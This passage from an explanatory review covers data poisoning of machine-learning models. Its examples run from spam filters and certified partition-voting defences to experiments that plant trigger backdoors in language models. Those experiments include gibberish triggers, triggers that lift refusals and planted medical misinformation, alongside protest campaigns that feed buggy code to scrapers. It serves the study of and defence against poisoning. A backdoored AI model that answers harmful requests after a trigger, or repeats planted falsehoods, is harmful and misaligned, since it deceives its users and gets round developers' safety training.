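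Real attacks meet these conditions only approximately. Word counts in an e-mail must be whole numbers, and most filters adjust to the data they receive. The theorem justifies searching for two points, but it doesn't guarantee that the best attack on a real spam filter has that form.

The attacker still has to decide what the poisoned model should look like. One of Koh and colleagues' attacks starts with decoy parameters, a harmful model that the attacker picks in advance and then tries to make the victim learn:

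1. Train several candidate models on the clean data mixed with mislabeled examples. These candidates make many mistakes but still fit much of the clean data.
2. Choose one candidate as the decoy and work out which examples the filters would permit if the victim's model were the decoy.
3. Search the permitted region for one point in each class, x₊ and x₋, that would make training settle at the decoy.
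4. Repeat with other candidates and keep the poison that does the most damage.

For a support vector machine, the third step means solving

ε₊x₊ − ε₋x₋ = g,

where g is the gradient of the clean data at the decoy, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the parts of the budget spent on each class. This is the condition for cancelling gradients that Lu and colleagues later applied to neural networks. Fixing the decoy also solves a problem with the loss filter, whose scores depend on a model that the victim hasn't trained yet. The attacker can calculate the scores from the decoy instead.

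These results concern linear classifiers and an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test set and the filters. An attacker with less information would have to guess the filters' limits. The victim could also delete identical messages, though the attacker could then vary the copies slightly. Even when the filters fail, the victim could notice the damage by testing the spam filter on a trusted hold-out set, where it would get a quarter of the messages wrong.

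### Why a simpler model can be easier to poison

Regularisation is a common way to stop a model from fitting oddities in its training data. The developer adds a penalty for large parameters, so that training minimises

average loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared parameters).

A larger λ means a stronger regularisation penalty. Koh and colleagues found that this usually made their attacks more harmful, although it might seem likely to stop a model from learning poison.

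A likely explanation is that fitting the poison sometimes does the least harm. Suppose the training data contains 100 copies of a message with a rare combination of words and the wrong label. A model with little regularisation can fit the wrong labels by giving those rare words large parameters, and still treat ordinary mail as before. A strong penalty discourages large parameters, so the model has to spread the adjustment over many small ones, including those of common words, and this changes its answers on ordinary mail.

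Stronger regularisation could still help the loss filter. It makes it harder for the model to fit poisoned examples that don't match the pattern in the rest of the data, so their loss stays high and the filter is more likely to discard them.

### Guarantees for filters

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter. They could get a limit from any model by adding its average clean loss to ε times its largest loss on an example the filter permits. Suya and colleagues later applied this bound to the clean model, while Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the model that gives the lowest limit. To do this, they repeatedly found the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model and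 then adjusted the model to reduce that loss. The examples they found also form an attack, and the gap between its damage and the limit shows how much more damage an unknown attack could do.

They combined the distance and slab filters and began with an ideal case in which the filters know the true centre of each class. For a support vector machine with a 30% poisoning budget, they obtained these error rates:

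| Task | Before attack | Upper limit, true centres known | Attack found, centres estimated from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | 10% | 22% |

None of the attacks tested got above 4% on either task when the filters used the true centres. When the filters estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift those estimates and place poison well outside the region that filters using the true centres would allow. Even so, both tasks remained safe with poisoning budgets of up to 5%.

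A victim with trusted examples could estimate the centres from those alone. This would help on the image tasks, but on the IMDB reviews, 3% poisoned data still raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the defence used the true centres. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker can alter a review in many ways without moving it suspiciously far from its class.

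The limits are approximate. They depend on the dataset being large enough for training loss to predict test loss, and on the filter keeping the clean examples the model needs. The proof also requires a convex loss, one with no separate local minima, which excludes neural networks. Calculating the limits requires clean data, which a victim under attack wouldn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using them to compare defences at the design stage.

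### Looking for unusual gradients

Poisoned examples can look ordinary and still have an unusual effect on training. Koh and colleagues point to a family of defences that search for outlying gradients instead of outlying examples. The victim trains a model, calculates each example's gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. The victim then removes the examples whose gradients lie farthest out in that direction and repeats the process with a new model.

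A little algebra shows why this can work. Suppose that poisoned examples make up a share α of the data and shift the average gradient by δ in some direction. Because they are few, their own gradients must lie about δ/α away from the clean average. This adds at least

δ² × (1 − α) ÷ α

to the variance in that direction. If α is 3% and δ is one standard deviation of the clean gradients, the poison adds about 32 times the clean variance, which is very easy to see. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation still more than doubles the variance. Clustering doesn't help the attacker here, because the increase depends on how far the poison moves the average.

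The guarantee holds only if the clean gradients don't vary too much. If the clean data includes many rare or difficult examples, their gradients may also be outliers, and the victim will remove those examples along with the poison. Koh and colleagues saw "plenty of room" to improve these methods in practice.

### Voting among separately trained models

Another approach is to limit the influence of any poison that gets into the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and classifies every new input by a vote among the models. Since each example belongs to only one part, adding or removing an example can change at most one vote.

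Suppose that 50 models classify a photograph, and 31 vote "frog", 12 vote "deer" and 7 vote for other classes. At worst, one poisoned example turns a "frog" vote into a "deer" vote, which narrows the lead by two. After nine such changes, the result is 22 to 21 and the answer is still "frog". After ten, it is 21 to 22 and the answer is "deer". This photograph is therefore certified against nine poisoned examples, whatever they look like. Apart from ties, the rule is

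certified number = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down.

The victim must assign examples to parts by a rule that depends only on the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values. If the victim assigned examples in order of arrival, an attacker could insert one early and move all the later ones to different parts. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part.

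More parts allow a larger guarantee, but each model then trains on less data. The last column below gives the number of insertions or removals at which guaranteed accuracy is still at least 50%.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote, no poison | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
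| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

On CIFAR-10, nine images are 0.018% of the training set. A 3% budget is 1,500 images. Certifying a single answer against that many would require a lead of 3,000 votes, so the victim would need at least 3,000 models, each trained on about 17 images.

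Levine and Feizi's guarantee overstates the threat from indiscriminate attacks because it assumes the attacker can choose new poison for every test image. A real attacker has to use the same poison against all of them, and the ten examples that change the model's prediction for one photograph of a frog may not affect its predictions for the other photographs.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by assigning each training example to several models in a planned pattern. There may not be much room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models need as few examples as any learner could. The low figures for CIFAR-10 would then be mainly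 due to the number of images a network needs to learn to recognise each class.

A version for label flips supports this explanation. If the victim trusts the images but not the labels, all the models can share features learned from the whole set of unlabeled images, and only the labels have to be divided. With 1,000 parts, each model trains on 50 labeled CIFAR-10 images but is right 75.83% of the time. The vote is right 89.02% of the time, and its accuracy is guaranteed to stay at or above 50% for up to 392 wrong labels.

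### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), partition voting was still the leading certified defence against general poisoning in April 2026. The paper's improvement to it applies only to label flips. The basic rule assumes that one flipped label can change a model's vote, but a model trained on thousands of labels usually takes more. The improved method calculates how many flips each model would need and finds the fewest that would change the result. In the vote of 31 to 12, the attacker has to change ten votes. If each takes at least five flips, the answer is certified against 49 flips instead of nine.

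This makes a few large parts competitive with many small ones. On CIFAR-10, 10 parts gave a median guarantee of 219 flips among correctly classified images, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 flips and 1,200 parts gave 82. Levine and Feizi's figure for CIFAR-10 is higher, at 392, but they had to train 1,000 models. They also used different models and a different median.

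Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model, without voting. On CIFAR-10, some of its answers were still guaranteed with up to 1,000 labels flipped, or 2% of the training set. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model. For real networks, it is an approximation that improves with width.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to language models that choose which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a small model. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5%, to make the system call a different valid tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Running the 500 copies one after another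 on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

Guarantees against arbitrary changes to longer text are much weaker. With 20 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, basic voting guaranteed only the first six tokens (words or pieces of words) of an average answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine poisoned examples. But a changed word doesn't always make an answer worse, so these figures understate how well voting would protect the quality of answers in practice.

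*CARVY-FL* (2026) extends voting to groups of participants in federated learning, since attackers can evade many other defences by sending updates that don't look like outliers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts voting to networks of linked items, where examples depend on one another.

Some certificates don't require the victim to change the training procedure. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows ordinary training step by step and calculates the range of values each parameter could take after any permitted poisoning. The highest average loss within these ranges is a limit on the damage from an indiscriminate attack. Keeping the ranges narrow is difficult. For a model with 10 parameters, 128 training examples and one flipped label, a quick method took two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of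 340. An exact method reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method for standard training that proves every true guarantee and no false ones.

None of these methods guarantees useful accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can add arbitrary images equal to 3% of the training set. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, that much poisoning lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 14 points.

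### Records, access limits and rollback

Much of the practical defence is ordinary security work. Cinà and colleagues recommend letting only trusted people change or approve training data, monitoring the system for signs of attack, and keeping an audit trail of who supplied or edited what. They also suggest collecting data at random times and places, which makes it harder to time an attack such as planting a false Wikipedia edit just before a snapshot is taken.

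A victim can also limit how much any one source contributes. If no account may supply more than 0.1% of the training examples, an attacker needs about 30 accounts to supply 3%. The limit only helps if accounts are hard to get, but Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an attacker can often inject data "simply by creating a user account".

The quickest repair is to go back to the previous model, which takes minutes if the victim has kept it. To build a clean replacement, the victim needs the exact version of the data behind each model and a record of where every example came from and when. The victim can then search for the bad data by retraining without some of the sources. If one of 64 sources is bad, leaving out half of the remaining sources each time will identify it in six rounds, or six weeks if each round takes a week. Poison spread over many sources is harder to find, because removing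 any one of them makes little difference.

Koh and colleagues discuss sanitising data by time window, which can expose poison that arrives in a burst. This works less well against an attacker who adds poison slowly, because every window then contains some. A slow attack also makes it harder to roll back to an earlier model, since there may be no recent one that is clearly clean. The operator of a spam filter can instead test how each new message affects the filter before adding it to the training data, but this takes extra computation for every message.

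After identifying the poison, the victim still has to remove its influence from the model. Sosnin and colleagues note that retraining large models from scratch can be prohibitively expensive. They describe an alternative in which the developer trains separate models on separate parts of the data from the start, as in partition voting, and later retrains only the models whose parts contained poison. If all the bad examples are in 3 of 50 parts, the victim has to redo only 6% of the work. But 100 bad examples scattered at random would affect about 43 of the 50 parts, so the victim would save little compared with retraining everything. Dividing the data can also lower the model's accuracy even when there is no attack.

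In the meantime, users get either a damaged model or an old one. A spam filter from two months ago wasn't trained on the last two months of spam, so its accuracy falls even though its training data were clean.

Sanitisation also discards good data. If 3% of the examples are poisoned, a filter that removes 5% of all examples throws away at least 2% of the clean ones, even if it catches all the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues set their filters to discard about 30%. The losses fall mostly on unusual examples, such as messages in a minority language, because a filter for outliers can't separate rare legitimate examples from poison. Dropping an entire source is simpler but loses more good data. If 1% of a forum's posts are poisoned, the victim loses 99 good posts for each bad one.

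## Can it be done to large language models?

Researchers have shown that a tiny amount of poisoned data can make a large language model write nonsense after a trigger or repeat falsehoods about one subject. Making the model worse at everything is probably much harder.

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. This first stage is called pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, developers use a smaller set of examples to turn the model into a helpful and safe assistant.

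### What would count as general damage?

Developers need several measures to tell whether a language model has become worse overall, because it does many tasks, such as writing programs, translating letters and answering medical questions. A spam filter, by comparison, has one task and one error rate.

The broadest is the loss on held-out text, which shows how well the model predicts documents it hasn't seen. Researchers often convert this loss to perplexity:

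perplexity = exp(average loss per token).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 5% has a perplexity of 20, and a worse model has a higher perplexity. Perplexity covers every subject in the held-out text, but it is a poor test of truthfulness because a false sentence may differ from a true one by a single word.

Benchmarks test the model's answers directly. For code, the developer can run the programs the model writes and count how many pass a set of tests. But a benchmark covers only the questions its makers included, and the overall score on a general benchmark can hide a serious problem in one field, just as a classifier's overall accuracy can hide an attack on a subgroup.

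The right measure therefore depends on what the attacker wants:

| Aim | Where the model should fail | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answers everywhere | All ordinary requests | Held-out loss, broad benchmarks, code tests |
| Worse answers in one field | Requests about that field | Detailed fact-checking in that field |
| Nonsense after a trigger | Requests containing the trigger | Tests that happen to include the trigger |

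Only the first aim is indiscriminate. The best-known experiments concern the other two.

### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest pre-training poisoning experiments up to that time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. For the other 36, all from the two smaller sizes, they used either half or twice that ratio.

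The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then randomly chosen tokens. The researchers then had the models continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how hard text is to predict. High perplexity usually indicates gibberish, so they considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

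With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was still vulnerable, although it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

This is a backdoor, not an indiscriminate attack. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, and the models did. In graphs that Anthropic published with the study, the perplexity of text the models generated without the trigger stays low and flat throughout training, whether they received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. This suggests that 250 documents don't lower a model's general quality, although perplexity would not reveal a small loss of accuracy.

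Short accounts of the study often omit this distinction. For example, the summary line of *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) says that fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a language model, but does not mention a trigger.

Souly and colleagues also tried other backdoors. They resumed training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

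In another test, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on a small dataset) so that it would answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned chatbot scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison.

Anthropic notes that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pre-training would survive realistic post-training.

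### Poison that survives later training

An earlier experiment did test this. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They devoted 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, to poison. Afterwards, they gave the models ordinary post-training for helpfulness and safety, over which the imagined attacker had no control. They tested four attacks:

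| Attack | Trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Reveal the private text in the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefer the wrong side of a comparison | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

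The gibberish attack still worked when Zhang and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.001% of the text, or a million tokens.

They also checked for general damage. Without the trigger, the models poisoned to write gibberish produced it no more often than clean models did. These models were trained on up to 100 million tokens of poison, over 200 times as much as in the 250-document attack. But the test counted only answers with a perplexity above 100, so it would have missed smaller damage, such as a model becoming slightly worse at arithmetic.

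The last attack in the table is the closest to an indiscriminate one because it needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas or California is larger. They wrote conversations in which an assistant always favoured the same product in a pair or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. They then tested poisoned models on new wordings of the same questions. Texas is much larger than California, but one poisoned model wrote that it is slightly smaller.

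This attack affects only the chosen comparisons, so it is a set of narrow attacks on one model, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as changing the model "globally" because it affects anyone who asks about those comparisons. Extending it to everything the model knows could take far more poisoned data. If the 100 million poisoned tokens were spread evenly over the 100 comparisons, each received about a million. At that rate, corrupting 10,000 comparisons would take 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the training set. The attack might work with much less, but Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only for the gibberish attack.

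### False medical knowledge

An attack can target a subject as broad as medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to test medical language models.

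One piece of the misinformation was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the hospital of Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who worked on the research. Oermann's team also showed that an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's code, where human visitors would not see them but a scraper might collect them.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that benchmarks can also fail to detect poisoning during fine-tuning. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored close to clean versions on medical benchmarks.

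A benchmark can miss such damage because it covers only a small part of medicine. A model may correctly answer a benchmark question about which drug treats a common infection and still repeat a planted falsehood about a particular operation. Alber and colleagues therefore checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The F1 score, which accounts for both catches and false alarms, was 85.7%, which implies that about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

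Whether this attack counts as indiscriminate depends on the model being attacked. Medicine is only one of many fields a general chatbot covers, so there the attack targets a subgroup of requests. If the model answers only medical questions, spreading misinformation across the whole of medicine to raise its average error would be an indiscriminate attack. But the damage would have to be widespread to raise that average noticeably, and the benchmark results suggest that it wasn't.

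### Does the number of poisoned documents matter, or their share?

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, larger training sets give no protection, and the largest models become easier to attack because there are more places to plant the same few documents. If the share matters, the attacker has to plant more documents as the dataset grows.

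The number of poisoned documents seems to decide whether a model learns to produce gibberish when it sees a trigger. A plausible explanation is that the trigger practically never occurs in clean text, so adding clean text doesn't contradict the poison. This fits Jagielski and colleagues' theorem about subgroups, in which the attacker needs about as many false examples as the subgroup has real ones. Texts containing the trigger form a subgroup with practically no real examples, so the attacker only has to supply enough false ones for the model to learn the pattern at all. That took more than 100 documents in Souly and colleagues' tests.

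Ordinary requests are different because the clean text is full of relevant examples. An idealised model shows how much this could help. Suppose that a share p of the training documents is poison, and that the model learns exactly how common every possible document is in the mixture. It then gives a document x the probability

(1 − p) × C(x) + p × R(x),

where C(x) is the probability of x in clean text and R(x) is its probability in the poison. The second term can't be negative, so the total is at least (1 − p) × C(x). With 0.1% poison, every clean document therefore keeps at least 99.9% of its probability, no matter what the attacker writes. Perplexity on clean text could rise from 10 to 10.01 at most. For this ideal learner, the share sets the limit, and 250 documents among 200 million would do practically no general damage.

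Unlike an ideal learner, a real model has limited capacity and learns in small steps, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Lu and colleagues' poison lowered the accuracy of image classifiers far more than its share of the data would suggest, but their attacker knew the training data and the model's design. Someone who posts bad text on the web knows neither, and could not easily calculate such poison for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

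Attacks on one field probably lie between the two cases. Suppose a training set has 1,000 documents about a rare disease. An attacker who adds 1,000 false ones supplies half of the documents about it, even if they are a negligible share of the whole set. If the developer doubles the dataset and finds twice as many genuine documents about the disease, the attacker has to write twice as many false ones to keep the same share. Supplying a large share of the material on one subject would help explain how one token in 100,000 could cause medical errors without damaging the model's other abilities.

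These arguments come from simple models of learning, and neither of the two pre-training studies shows whether untriggered damage depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues varied the number and the share separately, but only for backdoors. Zhang and colleagues tested untriggered falsehoods, but trained every model on the same amount of text, so they couldn't separate the two effects. An experiment could do so by keeping the number of untriggered poisoned documents fixed, adding clean data, and measuring held-out loss, benchmark scores and code correctness at each dataset size.

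### Poisoning as protest

The organisers of Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, want to cause general damage. In a statement quoted by Futurism, they say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". They are not seeking profit or an advantage over a competitor. According to an anonymous member, some of the people involved work for major American AI companies. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) put their number at five and also reported a milder aim, to draw attention to the weaknesses of AI systems.

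The links that website owners hide in their pages lead to computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and the organisers promise "a practically endless stream" of it. Although the aim is to damage the model indiscriminately, the material is code, so any effect would probably show up first in the model's programming. A developer would do better to look for it with code tests than with perplexity on general text.

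Red Hot Cyber reported that the organisers drew on the 250-document study. That study supports their plan less than it may seem to, because its few documents worked by linking gibberish to a phrase that appeared nowhere else, whereas faulty code without a trigger has to compete with all the working code in the training set.

Others soon took up the idea. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for the forum software Discourse, places the hidden links on every page shown to visitors who haven't logged in. By default, it also asks scrapers to stay away from the poisoned pages, so the poison should reach only scrapers that ignore such requests and is partly a penalty for doing so.

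A Reddit community named after the project set a goal of feeding scrapers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 250 billion tokens a day, nearly as much as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was trained on in total. But that is the amount websites would send out, and only the part developers choose to keep can affect a model.

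Another Reddit group devoted to poisoning started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story to people who asked whether he was dead.

This probably didn't damage any model. A system that writes search summaries can look up web pages when someone asks a question, so a false page can change its answer without any retraining. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who ran a similar test, spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put the journalist first. Leading chatbots repeated the claim less than 24 hours later. The page is unlikely to have gone through a new round of pre-training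 that quickly, despite the post's title. In such cases, the false answer can disappear as soon as the page is taken down.

Neither Futurism nor AdNews reports a comparison of models trained with and without the protesters' material, so these episodes are evidence of the motive but not of general damage.

### Filtering, and harm to users

Developers already filter web text before training, removing duplicate documents and pages that look like spam or gibberish. This would catch a crude attack. Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for unpredictable text might find their gibberish documents, but that false comparisons in fluent English would pass most filters. They add that filters can remove legitimate writing, including accounts of the lives of marginalised people.

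Poison Fountain's code should be harder to filter than gibberish because it looks like ordinary code, and an endless supply of new files would get around a filter that removes only exact copies. But critics in online discussions point out that the poison is public, so AI companies can collect it and use it to train a filter or teach a model to recognise the errors. Anthropic similarly calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. In Anthropic's view, attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into a training set, since someone with one guaranteed page could make it longer.

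The sources of the poison may also be too valuable to drop. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies are prepared to accept some poison from Reddit in exchange for the human writing there. Reddit took no action against the group behind the rabies story because it considers the posts obvious satire.

If the protesters succeeded, much of the harm would fall on people who have no say in how companies build AI. A programmer might copy a faulty security check from a chatbot, which would harm their customers too. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". An essay in Stuff (2026) places data poisoning in the tradition of civil disobedience and workplace sabotage. It mentions hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls, a tactic with the same problem, since guests end up with salt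 in their coffee.

Some supporters see the loss of reliability as a benefit. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter wrote that "loss in trust of LLM output cannot come soon enough". Another suggested that poisoning could work like copy protection, with good data for companies that pay and bad data for those that take it without permission. A third replied that the project's own statement reads instead as a plan to resist AI altogether.

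The organisers tell people who prefer regulation that it comes too late. The anonymous member argued that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and concluded, "What's left is weapons." Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems, but doubts that this amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content.

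One supporter on Hacker News had a more modest goal. Even if AI companies eventually overcame the poison, the commenter argued, every month in which their models were worse would leave another month for "real action". The length of any delay depends on what older data and models the companies can still use. Poison published in 2026 can't change copies of the web that they saved in 2025, and a company that finds its new model worse can keep offering the old one. It would lose some recent data and the money spent on the failed training run, possibly a large amount, but its users might never encounter the damaged model.

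## How can general damage prepare the way for a second attack?

The organisers of Poison Fountain want to make models worse as an end in itself. Other attackers may degrade a model only to make a later attack easier, in which case the poisoning is a precursor attack. The obvious targets are systems that defend against attacks, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors.

Poisoning can weaken an attack detector in two ways. It can cause so many false positives that people switch the detector off or ignore its alarms, or it can widen what the detector accepts as normal, so that more attacks go unflagged. The second is harder to notice, because the detector raises fewer alarms and its owner may assume there are fewer attacks.

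### A spam filter that blocks ordinary mail

Anti-spam companies were warning about false positives in 2006. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) cites a claim by one of them, Postini, about spammers who add innocent words to their messages. When a user marks such a message as spam, the filter also starts to count the innocent words as signs of spam. Sunbelt Blog's *What is the effect of Bayesian poisoning?* quotes Graham-Cumming's conclusion that the technique is real "but either impractical or defeatable".

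Two years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did it with a small number of very long e-mails. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In their scenario, an organisation trains one copy of the filter on everybody's mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week. The attacker can write anything in the body of an e-mail but doesn't control the headers. The organisation correctly labels all the attack e-mails as spam, so the attacker doesn't need any wrong labels.

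SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). The formula, which Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives in terms of message counts, amounts to

word score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word).

For rare words, the filter pulls this score towards a preset value. To score a new message, it combines the scores of up to 150 words, choosing those farthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores more than 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between.

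Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "gasket" appears in ten of the legitimate ones and no spam. Its score before the adjustment is 0. The attacker then sends 101 e-mails that contain "gasket". The word is now in 1.98% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.91. A common word's score is much harder to change. If "Monday" appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, 101 e-mails containing it raise its score only from 0.20 to 0.23.

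The attacker therefore does most of the damage through rare words. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) explains that this is enough because a typical message is quite likely to contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear in tomorrow's mail. The attacker can't predict which ones will appear, so the attack e-mails should contain them all.

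Nelson and colleagues showed that extra words never weaken the attack, because adding a word to an attack e-mail doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising one word's score never lowers the score of a message. The ideal attack e-mail would therefore contain every word that the victim might receive. They used two approximations of it, the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary and the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. An attacker needs to know only the victim's language to use either one.

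### What 1% of the messages did

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public research collection of 92,189 messages based on Enron's e-mails with spam added. Adding 101 e-mails made from the Usenet list, 1% of the training set, caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings found in real mail. The filter's treatment of spam hardly changed.

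The 1% is a share of messages, however, and the attack e-mails were much longer than ordinary ones. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack e-mails were 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. Each attack e-mail was therefore about 300 times as long as an average message. Even at 1%, the attacker wrote roughly three quarters of all the text the filter learned from.

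A limit on length would force the attacker to send far more e-mails. Putting each of the 90,000 words into 101 e-mails of normal length would take about 30,000 e-mails, three times the size of the original training set. The e-mails would also be less effective, because each word would appear in a smaller share of the spam. "Gasket" would score only 0.59, which SpamBayes ignores. Nelson and colleagues say that an attacker could adapt to checks on size, but they didn't test this. A shorter list of well-chosen words would help the attacker but would miss many of the rare ones.

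The spammer profits afterwards. A user who keeps finding real mail in the spam folder may turn the filter off or search the folder regularly, and will see the spammer's advertisements either way. The second attack is then ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues measured the filter's errors, not how people react to them, so the user's reaction is an assumption, though a reasonable one for a filter that people run themselves. *The War Against Spam*, Google's account of its own filtering, treats the fact that users rarely feel a need to check their spam folder as a sign that it seldom contains legitimate mail. Users who lost a third of their mail to the folder would quickly start checking it.

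An attacker can also aim this technique at one expected message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, by filling the spam with words that the bid is likely to contain. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 randomly chosen messages, with a clean training set of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a message's words and sent 300 e-mails, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. These e-mails can be much shorter than those in the untargeted attack, but the attacker has to know something about the message in advance.

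### Two ways to protect the filter

Nelson and colleagues' first defence tests each message before the filter learns from it. They drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trained one filter with the new message and one without it, and compared the filters' mistakes on the test messages. They repeated this five times and rejected the message if it did too much harm on average. With so few training messages, adding even one has a visible effect.

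In a small trial, this defence caught every dictionary e-mail and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary e-mail reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. The defence failed against e-mails aimed at a single future message, because a test on old mail can't detect harm to a message that hasn't arrived.

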